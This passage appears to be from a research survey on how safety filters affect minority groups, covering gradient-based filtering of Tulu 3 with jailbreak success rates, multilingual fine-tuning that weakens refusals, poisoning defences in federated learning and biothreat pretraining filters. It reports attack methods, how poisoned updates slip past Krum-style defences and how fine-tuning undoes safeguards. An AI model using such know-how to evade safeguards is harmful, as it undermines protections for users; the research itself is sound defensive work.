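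| Olmo 2 1B | ActorBreaker | 47.0% | 46.0% | 45.7% | 46.7% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GCG | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 9.3% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ActorBreaker | 41.7% | 43.7% | 43.3% | 41.3% | 37.7% |

SafeTulu had the lowest rate in every row. For Qwen, the rate fell from 47.7% to 37.0%, a relative drop of 22%. Having less data can't explain this drop, since random deletion made Qwen slightly easier to attack. Still, every model remained easy to attack by at least one method.

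The filter did little harm to general ability. Reddy and colleagues gave each model six tests, covering general knowledge, following instructions, programming, school and competition mathematics, and medicine. Accuracy fell by no more than one percentage point in any of the 24 comparisons with the full dataset. The three smaller models score close to chance on the medical questions, so that test could hardly have revealed a loss in them. None of the tests was multilingual, so they don't measure ability in the other languages of Tulu 3.

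Removing more data improved safety only up to a point. With Llama 3.2 1B, GCG attacks succeeded 33.7% of the time after the filter had removed 10% of the data, 30.3% after 20% and 39.0% after 40%, which was slightly worse than with no filter. Reddy and colleagues suggest that the filter had run out of damaging examples and begun to delete useful ones. Some of these were probably refusals. Even at 20%, the filter removed about 40% of WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, two sources that teach models to handle harmful requests. One deleted example is a plain refusal to help someone trade illegal pornography. A refusal's gradient may point towards unsafe answers because the refusal responds to the same kind of request.

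### Which sources lost data

Both filters in the table below removed 20% of the whole dataset, but they took it from different places.

| Source | Gradient filter | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| NuminaMath (competition mathematics) | 7.9% | 15.4% |
| Aya (instructions in many languages) | 11.7% | 19.2% |
| WildChat (users' conversations with chatbots) | 18.7% | 28.2% |
| School mathematics problems | 19.4% | 15.6% |
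| Science tasks | 21.3% | 15.7% |
| No Robots (instructions and answers written by people) | 31.9% | 20.2% |
| OASST1 and very small sources, combined | 35.8% | 21.0% |
| WildJailbreak | 39.4% | 32.8% |

The gradient filter removed far fewer examples from the multilingual Aya set than random deletion would have, so Aya's share of the dataset rose by about a tenth.

The smallest sources and OASST1 together lost 35.8% of their examples. Reddy and colleagues report them only as a group, so readers can't tell which of the small sources lost the most or what they contained. A small source may be the only one that covers a particular task or community, and the combined rate could hide the loss of nearly all of that source's examples.

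Gradient size may have contributed to these differences. He and colleagues found that raw gradients favoured short examples, so they scaled every gradient to the same length before comparing them. Reddy and colleagues' formula for their score is a plain inner product, so an example with a large gradient could score highly even if its alignment was modest. However, the deleted examples were clearly shorter than the others in only six of the 11 major sources.

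The judge removed between 15.4% and 15.7% of each of seven very different sources, which cover mathematics, code, tables and science. Reddy and colleagues infer that it reacts to surface content. A simpler explanation is that the judge gave most examples its safest score, 0 out of 5. Because the researchers broke ties at random, they would then have had to delete random examples from this large group to reach 20%. If they deleted about 15% of the examples scored 0, nearly three-quarters of the judge's deletions were random, and it scored only 4% or 5% of Aya and 15% of WildChat above 0.

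This weakens the case that filtering by gradients finds damaging data better than a judge does. When each filter removed only 5% or 10% of the data, so that fewer of the judge's deletions could be random, attack success rates on Llama 3.2 1B differed by at most 1.5 percentage points between the filters, which could be due to chance.

### Why English lost more

Reddy and colleagues give English a removal ratio of 1.46 in WildChat and 1.73 in Aya. Unfortunately, they define the ratio in three ways. Their method section compares the removal rate for English with the rate for the whole source, a table caption compares the removed examples with the kept ones, and their discussion of WildChat compares English with other languages. The definitions imply different removal rates:

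| Meaning of the ratio | English removed from WildChat | English removed from Aya |
|---|---|---|
| English against the whole source | 27% | 20% |
| English among removed examples against kept ones | 25% | 19% |
| English against other languages | 22% at most | 19% |

The choice of definition hardly matters for Aya, where English makes up only 6.7% of the examples and the other languages together lost about 11% of theirs under any definition. In WildChat, where most conversations are in English, the last definition fits poorly with the paper's other figures. It implies that the removal rate for the other languages together was at least 68% of the overall rate, but the rate for each major one was only 26% to 65% of the overall rate. The first definition fits these figures, and under it the filter removed 27% of the English conversations and between 5% and 12% of those in each other major language.

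Reddy and colleagues suggest that the result may be due to how clean Tulu 3 is. That could explain why the filter found little to remove in other languages, but not why it found more in the English data, which went through the same cleaning.

The low removal rates may also arise because the unsafe reference answers are in English, though this is a conjecture. Texts in the same language share vocabulary and grammar, so their gradients may align for reasons unrelated to safety. This is plausible because Yang found that changing the dialect can alter a gradient more than changing the problem, and two languages differ far more than two dialects do. Researchers could test the conjecture by translating the unsafe answers into Hindi or Portuguese and scoring the dataset again. If examples in those languages then rose in the ranking, the choice of references would explain their low removal rates.

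If so, speakers of other languages would have kept more of their data partly because the filter was bad at finding damaging examples in their languages. Sabadin and colleagues' word list had an extreme form of this problem, since it never flagged Hindi written in Latin letters.

Users of different languages may also have different kinds of conversation. The filter deleted a WildChat example consisting of the greeting "hi" and a short reply, and kept one that requests a story in Filipino. Reddy and colleagues suspect that direct answers weaken safety more than elaborate ones, perhaps because they reinforce a habit of immediate compliance. If English users ask for more quick answers, their conversations would score higher regardless of the references' language.

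### Safety drift in other languages

Fine-tuning in other languages can weaken refusals more than fine-tuning in English, which is another reason it is surprising that English lost more. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) used a language model to help write 1,000 harmless English examples and to translate them into eight languages, including Spanish and Irish. They fine-tuned six small models on each version separately, then gave the models 440 harmful requests in both English and the language of the fine-tuning data. The table shows the share of requests that three of the models answered.

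| Model | Fine-tuning language | English requests, before | After | Requests in that language, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | English | 30.2% | 65.5% | – | – |
| Gemma-3-1B | Portuguese | 30.2% | 72.0% | 17.7% | 60.3% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Hindi | 30.2% | 76.8% | 16.6% | 42.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | English | 34.5% | 38.4% | – | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Portuguese | 34.5% | 49.5% | 13.2% | 25.8% |
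| Llama-3.2-1B | Hindi | 34.5% | 50.5% | 23.0% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | English | 83.2% | 69.8% | – | – |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2% | 72.5% | 65.7% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Hindi | 83.2% | 36.5% | 42.3% | 4.8% |

The same content had very different effects depending on the language and the model. Fine-tuning in Hindi made Llama answer harmful requests more often in English and less often in Hindi. Qwen answered harmful requests less often after fine-tuning, but this is probably not a gain in safety, because it also answered harmless requests less often and may have deteriorated overall.

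Hawkins and colleagues' results do not contradict SafeTulu's. They trained each model on one language at a time, while Tulu 3 mixes many languages with a great deal of English. In the two smallest Gemma and Llama models, tests in the fine-tuning language also showed larger increases for languages with more text online, which at least matches the direction of SafeTulu's removal rates.

Their results expose a gap in how Reddy and colleagues tested safety, since the attacks used English requests. With Gemma-3-4B, fine-tuning in English left the answers to harmful English requests almost unchanged, and fine-tuning in other languages generally made the model refuse more of them. But after fine-tuning in Portuguese, the model answered four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. Part of this increase may come from the model getting better at Portuguese, because a model that barely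 understands a request can't give a harmful answer to it, but the answers are equally harmful whatever the cause. SafeTulu could have a similar weakness in the languages its filter mostly left alone, and an English test would not reveal it.

Hawkins and colleagues also warn against filters that treat small changes to the model as safe. In five of the six models, fine-tuning on English moved the internal representation of harmful requests furthest from its starting point, yet often changed refusals the least.

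### Coverage as a safety matter

Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* that people whose language has little digital text get answers that are both more harmful and less relevant. Their main evidence is a 2024 evaluation of GPT-4 in 19 languages. The rate of harmful output was 1% in English and 35% in low-resource languages such as Hausa and Javanese, while the model followed instructions nearly 100% of the time in English and about 80% of the time in the low-resource languages. GPT-4 is now an old model, and Lucas and colleagues call for others to replicate the findings.

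They favour a shortage of data as the explanation. They cite an experiment in which Llama 2, before safety training, gave harmful answers at similar rates in high-resource languages (77.4%) and low-resource languages (80.4%). Safety training lowered these rates to 35.6% and 57.0%, so the drop was nearly twice as large in high-resource languages. The reward models that guide such training picked the better of two answers in low-resource languages only 49% to 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

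Lucas and colleagues also tested 20 safety classifiers on 50 dialects of English. Average accuracy was 82.8% on Standard American English and 67.1% on the dialects. Training on dialect examples reduced the gap to 0.2 percentage points or less, although the classifiers still missed more harmful text in six of the dialects, by about six points. Lucas and colleagues emphasise this remaining gap as evidence that later training can't fully make up for what pretraining lacked. But given how much the average gap shrank, labelled examples in a dialect seem very valuable for safety, and a filter that deletes them could make a model less safe for the people who speak it.

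This complicates the choice of a removal rate for each language. Deleting too many Hausa examples could leave a model without enough Hausa to learn to recognize harmful requests, and deleting too few could keep the examples that weaken its refusals. A fixed quota for each language would prevent the first problem but not the second, because the filter would still have to rank the Hausa examples correctly. Reddy and colleagues provide an online tool that lets users change the removal fraction or filter only certain sources, so a developer could try different settings for the multilingual data. The developer would need safety and capability tests in each language to choose between them.

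### Other ways to compare data with a reference

Several other filters rank fine-tuning data against examples of safe or unsafe behaviour, and the choice of those examples could affect groups in similar ways.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, measure safety by the first word of a model's reply to a harmful request:

safety score = score for "I" − score for "Sure"

Refusals often begin with "I", as in "I cannot", and compliant answers with "Sure", so the filter uses these first words to score a model's safety. It estimates how much training on each example would lower the score and removes the examples that would lower it most, typically those more than two standard deviations above the average effect. When 100 harmful examples were mixed into 1,000 dialogue summaries, filtering cut the attack success rate of Llama-3.1-8B from 98% to 1%. Developers run the filter only if a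 fine-tuned model fails a safety test, so most harmless datasets would lose no examples.

When GradShield does run, its reliance on two English words, "I" and "Sure", could cause errors in other languages. An example that weakens refusals in Portuguese may barely change the balance between those words, and a harmless one might shift it by teaching the model to begin replies differently. The cut-off would also remove a larger share of the examples from any group with higher scores, as in the earlier two-group example. Hu and colleagues show how scores differ between datasets, but give no removal rates by language or group.

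*SEAL* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) learns a weight for each example instead of calculating a score once. It trains two copies of a model side by side, one on the weighted fine-tuning data alone and the other on that data plus a set of safe answers. If the second copy predicts an example worse than the first does, the example probably conflicts with the safe answers, and its weight falls. The developer then keeps the examples with the highest weights.

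Comparing two copies should partly protect unusual text, because the difference between them may be small even when both predict a dialect badly. But Shen and colleagues also offer a version that drops the first copy to save memory and lowers an example's weight in proportion to its loss under the remaining copy. This version is much closer to an ordinary loss filter and carries the same risk for any group whose text the model predicts badly.

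*Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* (2026) describes a filter based on optimal transport, which measures the distance between two collections of points. The filter represents each example by a model's internal activations and weights the examples to bring the dataset closer to 50 safe examples from the same task and further from 5,000 harmful ones. It then keeps the top 80% of examples. On a general instruction dataset in which a tenth of the examples were harmful, the share of harmful replies from Llama-3.1-8B fell from 42.6% to 19.7%, compared with 36.0% for random selection and 36.1% for SEAL. The paper does not break down its main results by language or group.

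The choice of the 50 safe examples strongly affects the results. Replacing them with safe examples from a general dataset raised the rate of harmful replies to 54.3%, higher than with no filter. The paper acknowledges that a biased reference set could distort the weights. Even a fairly chosen set this small will often miss minorities. If 2% of a dataset is in some dialect, a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of containing no examples of it. The filter would then score every example in the dialect by its distance from text in other varieties.

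## Rejecting outlying clients in federated learning

The filters described so far score examples that the developer can read, but in federated learning the developer never sees the examples. Users' devices train the model on their own data and send back only the changes to its parameters, which a central server combines. A malicious device can send a harmful change, so researchers have designed rules to discard changes that differ too much from the rest. These rules can also discard changes from honest users whose data are unusual.

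### How a server combines updates

Google trains the next-word prediction in its Gboard phone keyboard this way, and Apple uses the method for its QuickType keyboard, according to Wang, Charles and colleagues (2021), in *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization*. Companies and hospitals that can't share records use it too. Each participating device or organisation is a client, and training proceeds in rounds:

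1. The server sends the current model to some of the clients.
2. Each client trains the model for a while on its own data.
3. The client returns its update, the difference between the new parameters and the old ones.
4. The server combines the updates and applies the result to the model.

In the standard method, which Salazar, Araujo and colleagues (2024) describe in *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning*, the server takes an average weighted by the number of examples:

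new model = old model + Σ (nₖ / n) × updateₖ

Here nₖ is the number of examples that client k holds and n is the total.

A plain average lets one client control the outcome. Suppose ten clients have equal weight, and the nine honest ones send updates to some parameter that add up to 13. The tenth can make the average −5 by sending −63. In *Ditto*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of such scaled-up updates on a model that classifies small pictures of clothing. Its accuracy was 91.1% without attackers, 75.3% when a tenth of the devices were malicious and 27.5% when half were.

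The server can't check clients' data to find out which of them are sending poisoned updates, so it has to compare the updates with one another. The usual rules for doing this assume that poisoned updates are far from honest ones and that all clients have similar data, as *A Survey of Trustworthy Federated Learning* (2023) points out, but real clients' data often differs.

### Krum, the median and the trimmed mean

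Three rules recur throughout this literature:

- **Coordinate-wise median.** For each parameter separately, the server takes the middle value of all the updates.
- **Trimmed mean.** For each parameter, the server drops a fixed number of the highest values and the same number of the lowest, then averages the rest.
- **Krum.** The server treats each update as a point in space and adds up the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where n is now the number of updates and f is the number of attackers it expects. It uses the single update with the lowest total and ignores all the others.

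A variant called Multi-Krum averages several of the lowest-scoring updates. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025) gives n − f as a common number of updates to average.

An example with ten clients and one parameter shows how these rules affect clients with rare data. Seven honest clients send 1, two honest clients with rare data send 3, and one attacker sends −5. The average of the nine honest updates is 13/9, or about 1.44.

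| Rule | Result | Rare clients included |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.80 | 2 |
| Trimmed mean, one dropped from each end | 1.25 | 1 |
| Trimmed mean, two dropped from each end | 1.00 | 0 |
| Median | 1.00 | 0 |
| Krum, expecting one attacker | 1.00 | 0 |
| Multi-Krum, expecting one attacker | 1.44 | 2 |
| Multi-Krum, expecting three attackers | 1.00 | 0 |

Multi-Krum recovers the honest clients' exact average if the server guesses the number of attackers correctly. But *Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2025) notes that many rules need an estimate of this number, which the server usually doesn't know. A cautious server will guess high, and Multi-Krum will then drop both rare clients along with the attackers.

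A trimmed mean discards the rare clients' updates even when nobody attacks. If the tenth client were honest and also sent 1, the true average would be 1.4, but dropping the two highest and two lowest values would still give 1.0.

A careful attacker can also look less suspicious than an honest client with rare data. Suppose the attacker sends 0 instead of −5. Its Krum score is then 7, while each client with rare data scores 24. Multi-Krum, correctly set for one attacker, now keeps the attacker and drops one of those clients, which gives a result of 1.11. Plain averaging would have given 1.30, which is closer to the honest average.

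### Honest clients that the defences reject

In *Attack of the Tails* (2020), Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues tested what happens to such clients in a simulation with 200 clients, ten of which took part in each round. The model learned to classify CIFAR-10 pictures, while an attacker tried to make it label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. CIFAR-10 contains no Southwest planes, so the researchers collected their own pictures and divided them between the attacker and ten honest clients.

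Krum never used an update from any of the ten honest clients with Southwest pictures. Multi-Krum occasionally used one, but only when several of these clients took part in the same round. The ten-client example suggests this is because a rare client's score falls if another client sends a similar update. With clients drawn at random, only about a third of the rounds that one of these clients joined would include another.

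Rejecting these clients can also make the model less safe. The attack grew weaker when honest clients held more of the rare pictures with correct labels, apparently because their training partly erased what the attacker had taught the model. A defence that rejects those clients loses this protection. Attackers who limited the size of their updates got past every defence in the study, and Krum sometimes selected the malicious update over the honest ones.

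The researchers measured fairness by dividing the lowest accuracy on any client's data by the highest, so that 1 means perfect equality. They gave 90 clients similar data and one honest client 588 extra pictures of planes from another airline, WOW. The Krum defence excluded both the attacker and this client. The model then did badly on the WOW planes, and the fairness ratio was lower than with no defence. This is an extreme case, because the unusual pictures made up about half of the client's data.

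Rance and Svoboda (2025), in *Can Private Machine Learning Be Fair?*, tested the defences with no attacker present. They call a model fair if it is equally accurate on different subpopulations of the data. In an artificial task with six clients, only one had examples of a particular input. Krum and the trimmed mean both rejected that client. Accuracy on all clients' data combined fell from 100% to 92%, but accuracy on the rejected client's data fell to 50%.

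The effect was much smaller on US census records spread randomly over ten clients. The accuracy gap between common and uncommon records grew by 0.53 percentage points with Krum and 1.95 with the trimmed mean. Rance and Svoboda also simulated an attacker who tried to make the model less accurate for women. The attack widened the gap between the sexes by 53 points with no defence and by less than 2 points with either defence. A developer who expected such attacks would have good reason to accept a slightly wider gap between common and uncommon records. However, spreading records randomly makes the clients' data similar, and the defences do the most harm when the data differ.

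In *The Impact of Data Distribution on Fairness and Robustness in Federated Learning*, Ozdayi and Kantarcioglu (2021) varied how much the data differed between clients. They used a defence that counts, for each parameter, how many clients want to raise it and how many want to lower it. If the clients disagree too much, the server moves the parameter in the opposite direction to the average, so it may reverse a change that only a minority of clients need. They measured unfairness as the gap in accuracy between the best and worst classes. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 with one attacker among ten clients.

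| Clients' data | Class gap, no defence | Class gap, defence | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most alike | 35.2 | 45.5 | 75.7% | 74.1% |
| In between | 32.0 | 63.1 | 74.6% | 69.4% |
| Least alike | 56.5 | 90.3 | 71.8% | 57.1% |

The defence cut the attack's success rate from about 90% to between 13% and 30%. But a gap of 90.3 points means the model got at least one class almost entirely wrong. On the clothing pictures, the defence clearly widened the gap only when the clients' data were least alike.

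*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* shows that when clients' data differ, the usual robust aggregation rules can prevent training from reaching a good model, even without an attacker. It proposes averaging updates in small random groups before applying a rule such as Krum. This makes the inputs to the rule more alike, but an attacker contaminates its whole group.

These experiments concern kinds of picture or record, whereas Touat and colleagues studied groups of people, using datasets on income and the use of medical services. They measured group fairness, or how evenly a model treats people who differ in an attribute such as race or gender. According to Salazar and colleagues, Touat's team found that standard defences can mistake honest minority clients for attackers and filter them out. The income data come from a 1994 census survey, and Salazar and colleagues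 warn that researchers have overused them.

How rejecting a client affects a minority group depends on whose data the client holds. On a phone keyboard, each client is usually one person, so the defence may reject most speakers of a dialect one by one. When the client is a hospital, its patients come from many groups, and rejecting it hurts a minority most if few other hospitals treat that minority's members.

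### Clipping an update instead of dropping it

A server can also clip large updates to a maximum size. In the ten-client example, a limit of 3 changes the attacker's −5 to −3 and leaves the honest updates unchanged, so the average is 1.0. The trimmed mean that drops two updates from each end also gives 1.0, but it would give the same result if the rare clients sent 1 or 100. With clipping, the rare clients' data still affect the average, which would fall to 0.6 if they sent 1 instead of 3.

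The drawback is that the attacker's update still counts. In the example, no limit raises the average above 1.0, and a limit of 1 makes the rare clients' updates identical to everyone else's. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) warns that clipping rules can introduce bias that grows with the number of attackers and the differences between clients' data.

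Clipping can fail abruptly as the share of attackers grows. Li and colleagues tested it on FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters in which each client holds one person's writing. When 10% of the clients sent scaled-up malicious updates, clipping raised accuracy from 51.7% to 79.5%. When 20% did, accuracy with clipping was 6.1%, worse than with no defence. Clipping also did little to preserve refusals in Bach and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments.

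Differentially private training combines clipping with random noise to make it hard to tell from the model whether it used a particular person's data. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019), Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that this reduces accuracy more for small groups than for large ones. For example, a model that guessed gender from photographs was less accurate on Black faces than on white ones, and private training widened the gap.

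Clipping and noise both contribute. A model learns common examples quickly and their gradients shrink, but rare examples keep producing large gradients, which clipping reduces. The noise is the same size however small a group is, while a smaller group contributes less to the average. In the ten-client example, the two rare clients raise the plain average by 0.4. A single rare client would raise it by 0.2, which noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 could easily hide.

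Some developers defend against poisoning with a weaker form of differential privacy that adds less noise. In *Attack of the Tails*, adding more noise reduced accuracy more on pictures of Southwest planes than on ordinary pictures. Rance and Svoboda report that weak differential privacy widened the gap between common and uncommon census records by 51.72 points, but this is weak evidence about a working model, because accuracy was only 75.7% and a model could score about 76% by predicting a low income for everybody.

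### A personal model for each client

Li and colleagues propose to ease the conflict by giving every client its own model. Their method, Ditto, trains a shared model w in the usual way. Each client k also trains a personal model vₖ to minimise:

loss of vₖ on the client's own data + (λ/2) ‖vₖ − w‖²

The second term penalises the personal model for moving away from the shared one. If λ is zero, each client learns alone, and if λ is very large, everyone gets the shared model. In the one-parameter example, suppose a defence has removed the influence of both rare clients, leaving the shared value at 1.0. If the best fit to a rare client's data is 3 and the loss is half the squared error, its personal value is (3 + λ) / (1 + λ), which is 2.0 when λ = 1 and 2.8 when λ = 0.1.

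Li and colleagues measured fairness as the standard deviation of accuracy across honest devices. The table gives average accuracy on FEMNIST, with the standard deviation in brackets, both in percentage points.

| Method | No attack | 20% of clients with wrong labels | 80% with wrong labels | 20% sending scaled-up updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model | 80.4 (11) | 77.3 (11) | 57.4 (15) | 31.4 (13) |
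| Each client alone | 62.8 (15) | 62.0 (14) | 60.7 (14) | 62.0 (14) |
| TERM | 80.9 (11) | 63.6 (15) | 47.8 (12) | 29.9 (11) |
| Ditto | 83.4 (9) | 80.2 (10) | 67.2 (13) | 61.3 (13) |

TERM is a fairness method that gives more weight to clients with high loss, but clients with wrong labels also have high loss. When 20% of clients had wrong labels, TERM did much worse than the ordinary shared model. In Li and colleagues' tests, defences such as Krum and the median either made accuracy less even across clients than ordinary training did or failed to stop the attack.

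The standard deviation is an incomplete measure of fairness because it can stay low when a model serves everyone badly. Under the scaled-up attack, TERM's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 29.9%, but its standard deviation was the same as with no attack.

Ditto helps most when a client has enough data to train on. In a simplified case, Li and colleagues find that the best λ is larger for devices with less data. A dialect speaker who has typed only a few messages therefore has to rely mainly on the shared model, which may have learned nothing from other speakers of the dialect. Personal models don't fix the shared one, and a company that wants to publish a single model can't use them.

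### Whether a fair defence needs group labels

In *FedTilt*, Zhang, Mares De La Cruz and Wang (2025) pursue two kinds of fairness, similar accuracy across clients and similar accuracy across the classes within each client's data. They also want the model to ignore corrupted examples. They build on the formula behind TERM, which replaces the average loss with:

tilted loss = (1/t) × log(average of e^(t × loss))

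A positive t gives examples with high loss more weight, and a negative t gives them less. Suppose nine examples have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 4. The unusual example gets 10% of the weight in ordinary training, 69% if t is 1, and 0.6% if t is −1. The formula works the same way whether the example is rare or corrupted, and Zhang and colleagues say that it is impossible to have the best fairness and the best robustness at once.

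As a compromise, FedTilt uses separate values of t at different levels. A client can use a positive t across classes, to help the class with the highest loss, and a negative t within each class, to ignore outliers. This requires class labels, which the clients already have, but no information about race or dialect. However, a rare group within a class can look like outliers. If a client's positive reviews include a few in a dialect that the model predicts badly, the negative t will give those reviews less weight.

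*Fairis* (Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues, 2026) uses group labels. In its setting, banks train a credit model together, and one of them deliberately makes the model discriminate while keeping it accurate. Each bank computes a disparity score F between 0 and 1, the difference between two groups in how often the model correctly predicts a favourable outcome. The server then weights each bank in proportion to η − F, where η is slightly above 1 so that the server never drops a bank completely. With η = 1.01, three banks with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8 get 47%, 42% and 11% of the weight.

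On Taiwanese credit data, this cut the attacker's weight by 41% to 54% compared with a rule that ignored disparity. It gave no protection when the honest banks' models were already unfair. The server receives only the scores, not anybody's group, but each bank must know its customers' groups. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could defeat the method by reporting a false score.

Fairis may also penalise an honest bank for having few minority customers. Suppose a model correctly approves 80% of creditworthy applicants in both groups, but the bank has only ten such applicants from the minority. Chance alone would give the bank an average score of about 0.1, reducing its weight by about a tenth before the server rescales the weights. The method is even less suitable for phone keyboards, because a client with one user has no second group to compare.

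Other methods try to work without group labels. *FedPCA* (2025) combines a client's loss with a measure of how well the model's internal features separate the classes, to tell noisy clients from ones that the model serves badly. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to learn, during training, how much each client should count. *FairRFL* (Augello, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) aims to stop "selfish" clients that skew the model towards their own data. An honest client with rare data also pulls the model towards its data, so a server could mistake it for a selfish one.

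Rance and Svoboda argue that no detector that looks only at updates can solve this problem for every task. The same update can be helpful in one task and harmful in another, and the server can't see how a client produced it. The server therefore needs some outside information, though not necessarily each client's group. Valadi, Qiu and colleagues' *FedVal* has the server score updates on its own test data and needs nothing extra from clients. Accuracy on under-represented labels rose from 32% to 53%. The method works only for groups included in the server's test data, so a developer still has to find examples from a minority before the server can protect it.

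A server that evaluates updates one round at a time can wrongly reject an honest client, even with a good test set. Rance and Svoboda tried rejecting updates that made the model less fair on known attributes. With this rule, an attack on CIFAR-10 widened the accuracy gap by only 0.34 points. But in another artificial task, the server rejected the one honest client with enough examples of a rare input, and accuracy on that client's data fell from 100% to 75%. Learning from new data can make a model temporarily less fair, and the server had rejected the client before the model could improve.

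## Removing dangerous knowledge from pretraining data

Developers who want a model to know little about biological weapons or hacking deliberately remove those subjects from its pretraining data. In federated learning, by contrast, a server that rejects an unusual client has mistaken rare data for an attack. Virologists, vaccine makers, software security teams and others in neighbouring fields may lose coverage of their work because their text shares much of its vocabulary, and many of its facts, with the text that developers want to remove.

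As with toxic text, the case for deletion is strongest when a developer publishes the model's weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) note that fine-tuning consistently undoes earlier safeguards within several hundred steps, because a model trained to refuse still has the knowledge. They tested whether a model never trained on the dangerous text would resist such fine-tuning for longer.

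### A term list and a classifier for biology

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, first on 500 billion tokens of English web text and then on 50 billion tokens of a mix with more instructions and specialist writing. Their filter has two stages:

1. A language model extracts key terms from 24,453 scientific documents related to biological threats. Training documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the dataset.
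2. A small classifier reads the flagged documents and returns those it considers harmless. It learned from biology documents that experts had labelled as threat-related or ordinary, along with general text.

The second stage is there to spare ordinary biology, but the two main filtered models made little use of it:

| Model | Web documents removed | Specialist mix removed |
|---|---|---|
| Strong filter | 8.42% (list only) | 9.36% (list only) |
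| Weak filter | 8.42% (list only) | 4.96% (list and classifier) |

In the specialist mix, the classifier cleared 47% of the documents the list flagged. If it would have cleared the same share of flagged web documents, nearly half of those deletions were unnecessary by the researchers' own standard. The true share could be higher or lower, because these terms appear in web pages for different reasons than in scientific papers. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little, as OpenAI had with DALL·E 2. The researchers estimate that the classifier needs less than 1% of the computation used for training, so computation was not a large obstacle to using it.

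As with C4's blocklist, long documents are more likely to be caught, so the filter probably removed more than 8.42% of the web text.

### What the filtered models no longer knew

O'Brien and colleagues measured the unwanted knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of questions on subjects close to biological weapons. The questions are harmless, and some cover legitimate work. One of the six categories is research on viral vectors, which gene therapists use to deliver genes to patients. A low score in this category counts as a success for the filter, but it also means the model is less useful to gene therapists.

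The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the other options. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models treated with circuit breaking, a fine-tuning method that scrambles a model's internal activations on an unwanted subject.

The filter's main advantage was that the knowledge was hard to put back. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of threat-related scientific text, the filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with earlier safeguards. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not raise the filtered models' scores.

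This seems to conflict with Maini and colleagues' finding that deleting harmful pages, instead of rewriting them, made a model less safe. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the effect of deletion depends on what the developer wants to remove. A model can insult people or agree to a harmful request without precise knowledge, so deleting examples of such behaviour does not prevent it. Scientific facts are precise and appear in relatively few documents, so a model is unlikely to work them out from the rest of its data.

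### The effect on ordinary biology

O'Brien and colleagues found no apparent loss of ability outside biology. They tested general knowledge with 53 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a set of exam questions. They also tested common sense and reading comprehension. They tested harmless biology with MMLU's high-school and college biology questions, but there are only about 450 of these, so a drop of two or three percentage points could be chance.

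Both sets leave out virology and medical genetics because these subjects overlap heavily with WMDP-Bio. That makes sense for checking whether the filter damages unrelated knowledge. But the model could become much less useful to a virology student without affecting the results on either set, and virology is where the filter is most likely to remove harmless text.

The model's resistance to relearning also hinders some honest users. A laboratory that wants to adapt the open model to study ordinary viruses faces the same difficulty as an attacker, and may not have 300 million tokens of suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues expect obtaining good data to be the main obstacle for attackers, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make.

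An easier way around the gap is to give the model the missing information in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when they could read the abstract. This helps both virologists and attackers who have the relevant paper. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the abstracts, which hinders both groups. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and also supplied the text.

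A company that keeps its model's weights private could follow O'Brien and colleagues' suggestion and let only trusted users connect the model to a database of sensitive knowledge. Specialists would then regain most of the knowledge the filter removed, provided the company recognised their expertise. A university virologist could probably prove this expertise more easily than a self-taught security researcher.

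### Deleting passages instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or delete a whole document, even if only one sentence is about the unwanted subject. Token-level filtering deletes only that sentence, or sometimes only a few words. Suppose a dataset has 10 medical papers and 20 other articles, each 1,000 tokens long. Medical content makes up 80% of each paper and 2% of each article.

| What the filter removes | Medical tokens removed | Other tokens removed |
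|---|---|---|
| The ten papers | 8,000 of 8,400 | 2,000 |
| Every document with medical content | 8,400 of 8,400 | 21,600 |
| Only the medical tokens | 8,400 of 8,400 | 0 |

A document filter has to delete 19,600 harmless tokens to remove the last 400 medical ones. Leaving those 400 in may not be safe, because models can learn from short fragments. GPT-2, for example, learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English pages.

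In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) compared two ways of filtering tokens from pretraining data. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it while keeping biology, training models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu. In one method, the model reads the medical tokens but doesn't learn to predict them. The other method, called removal, replaces them with a blank marker and was more effective.

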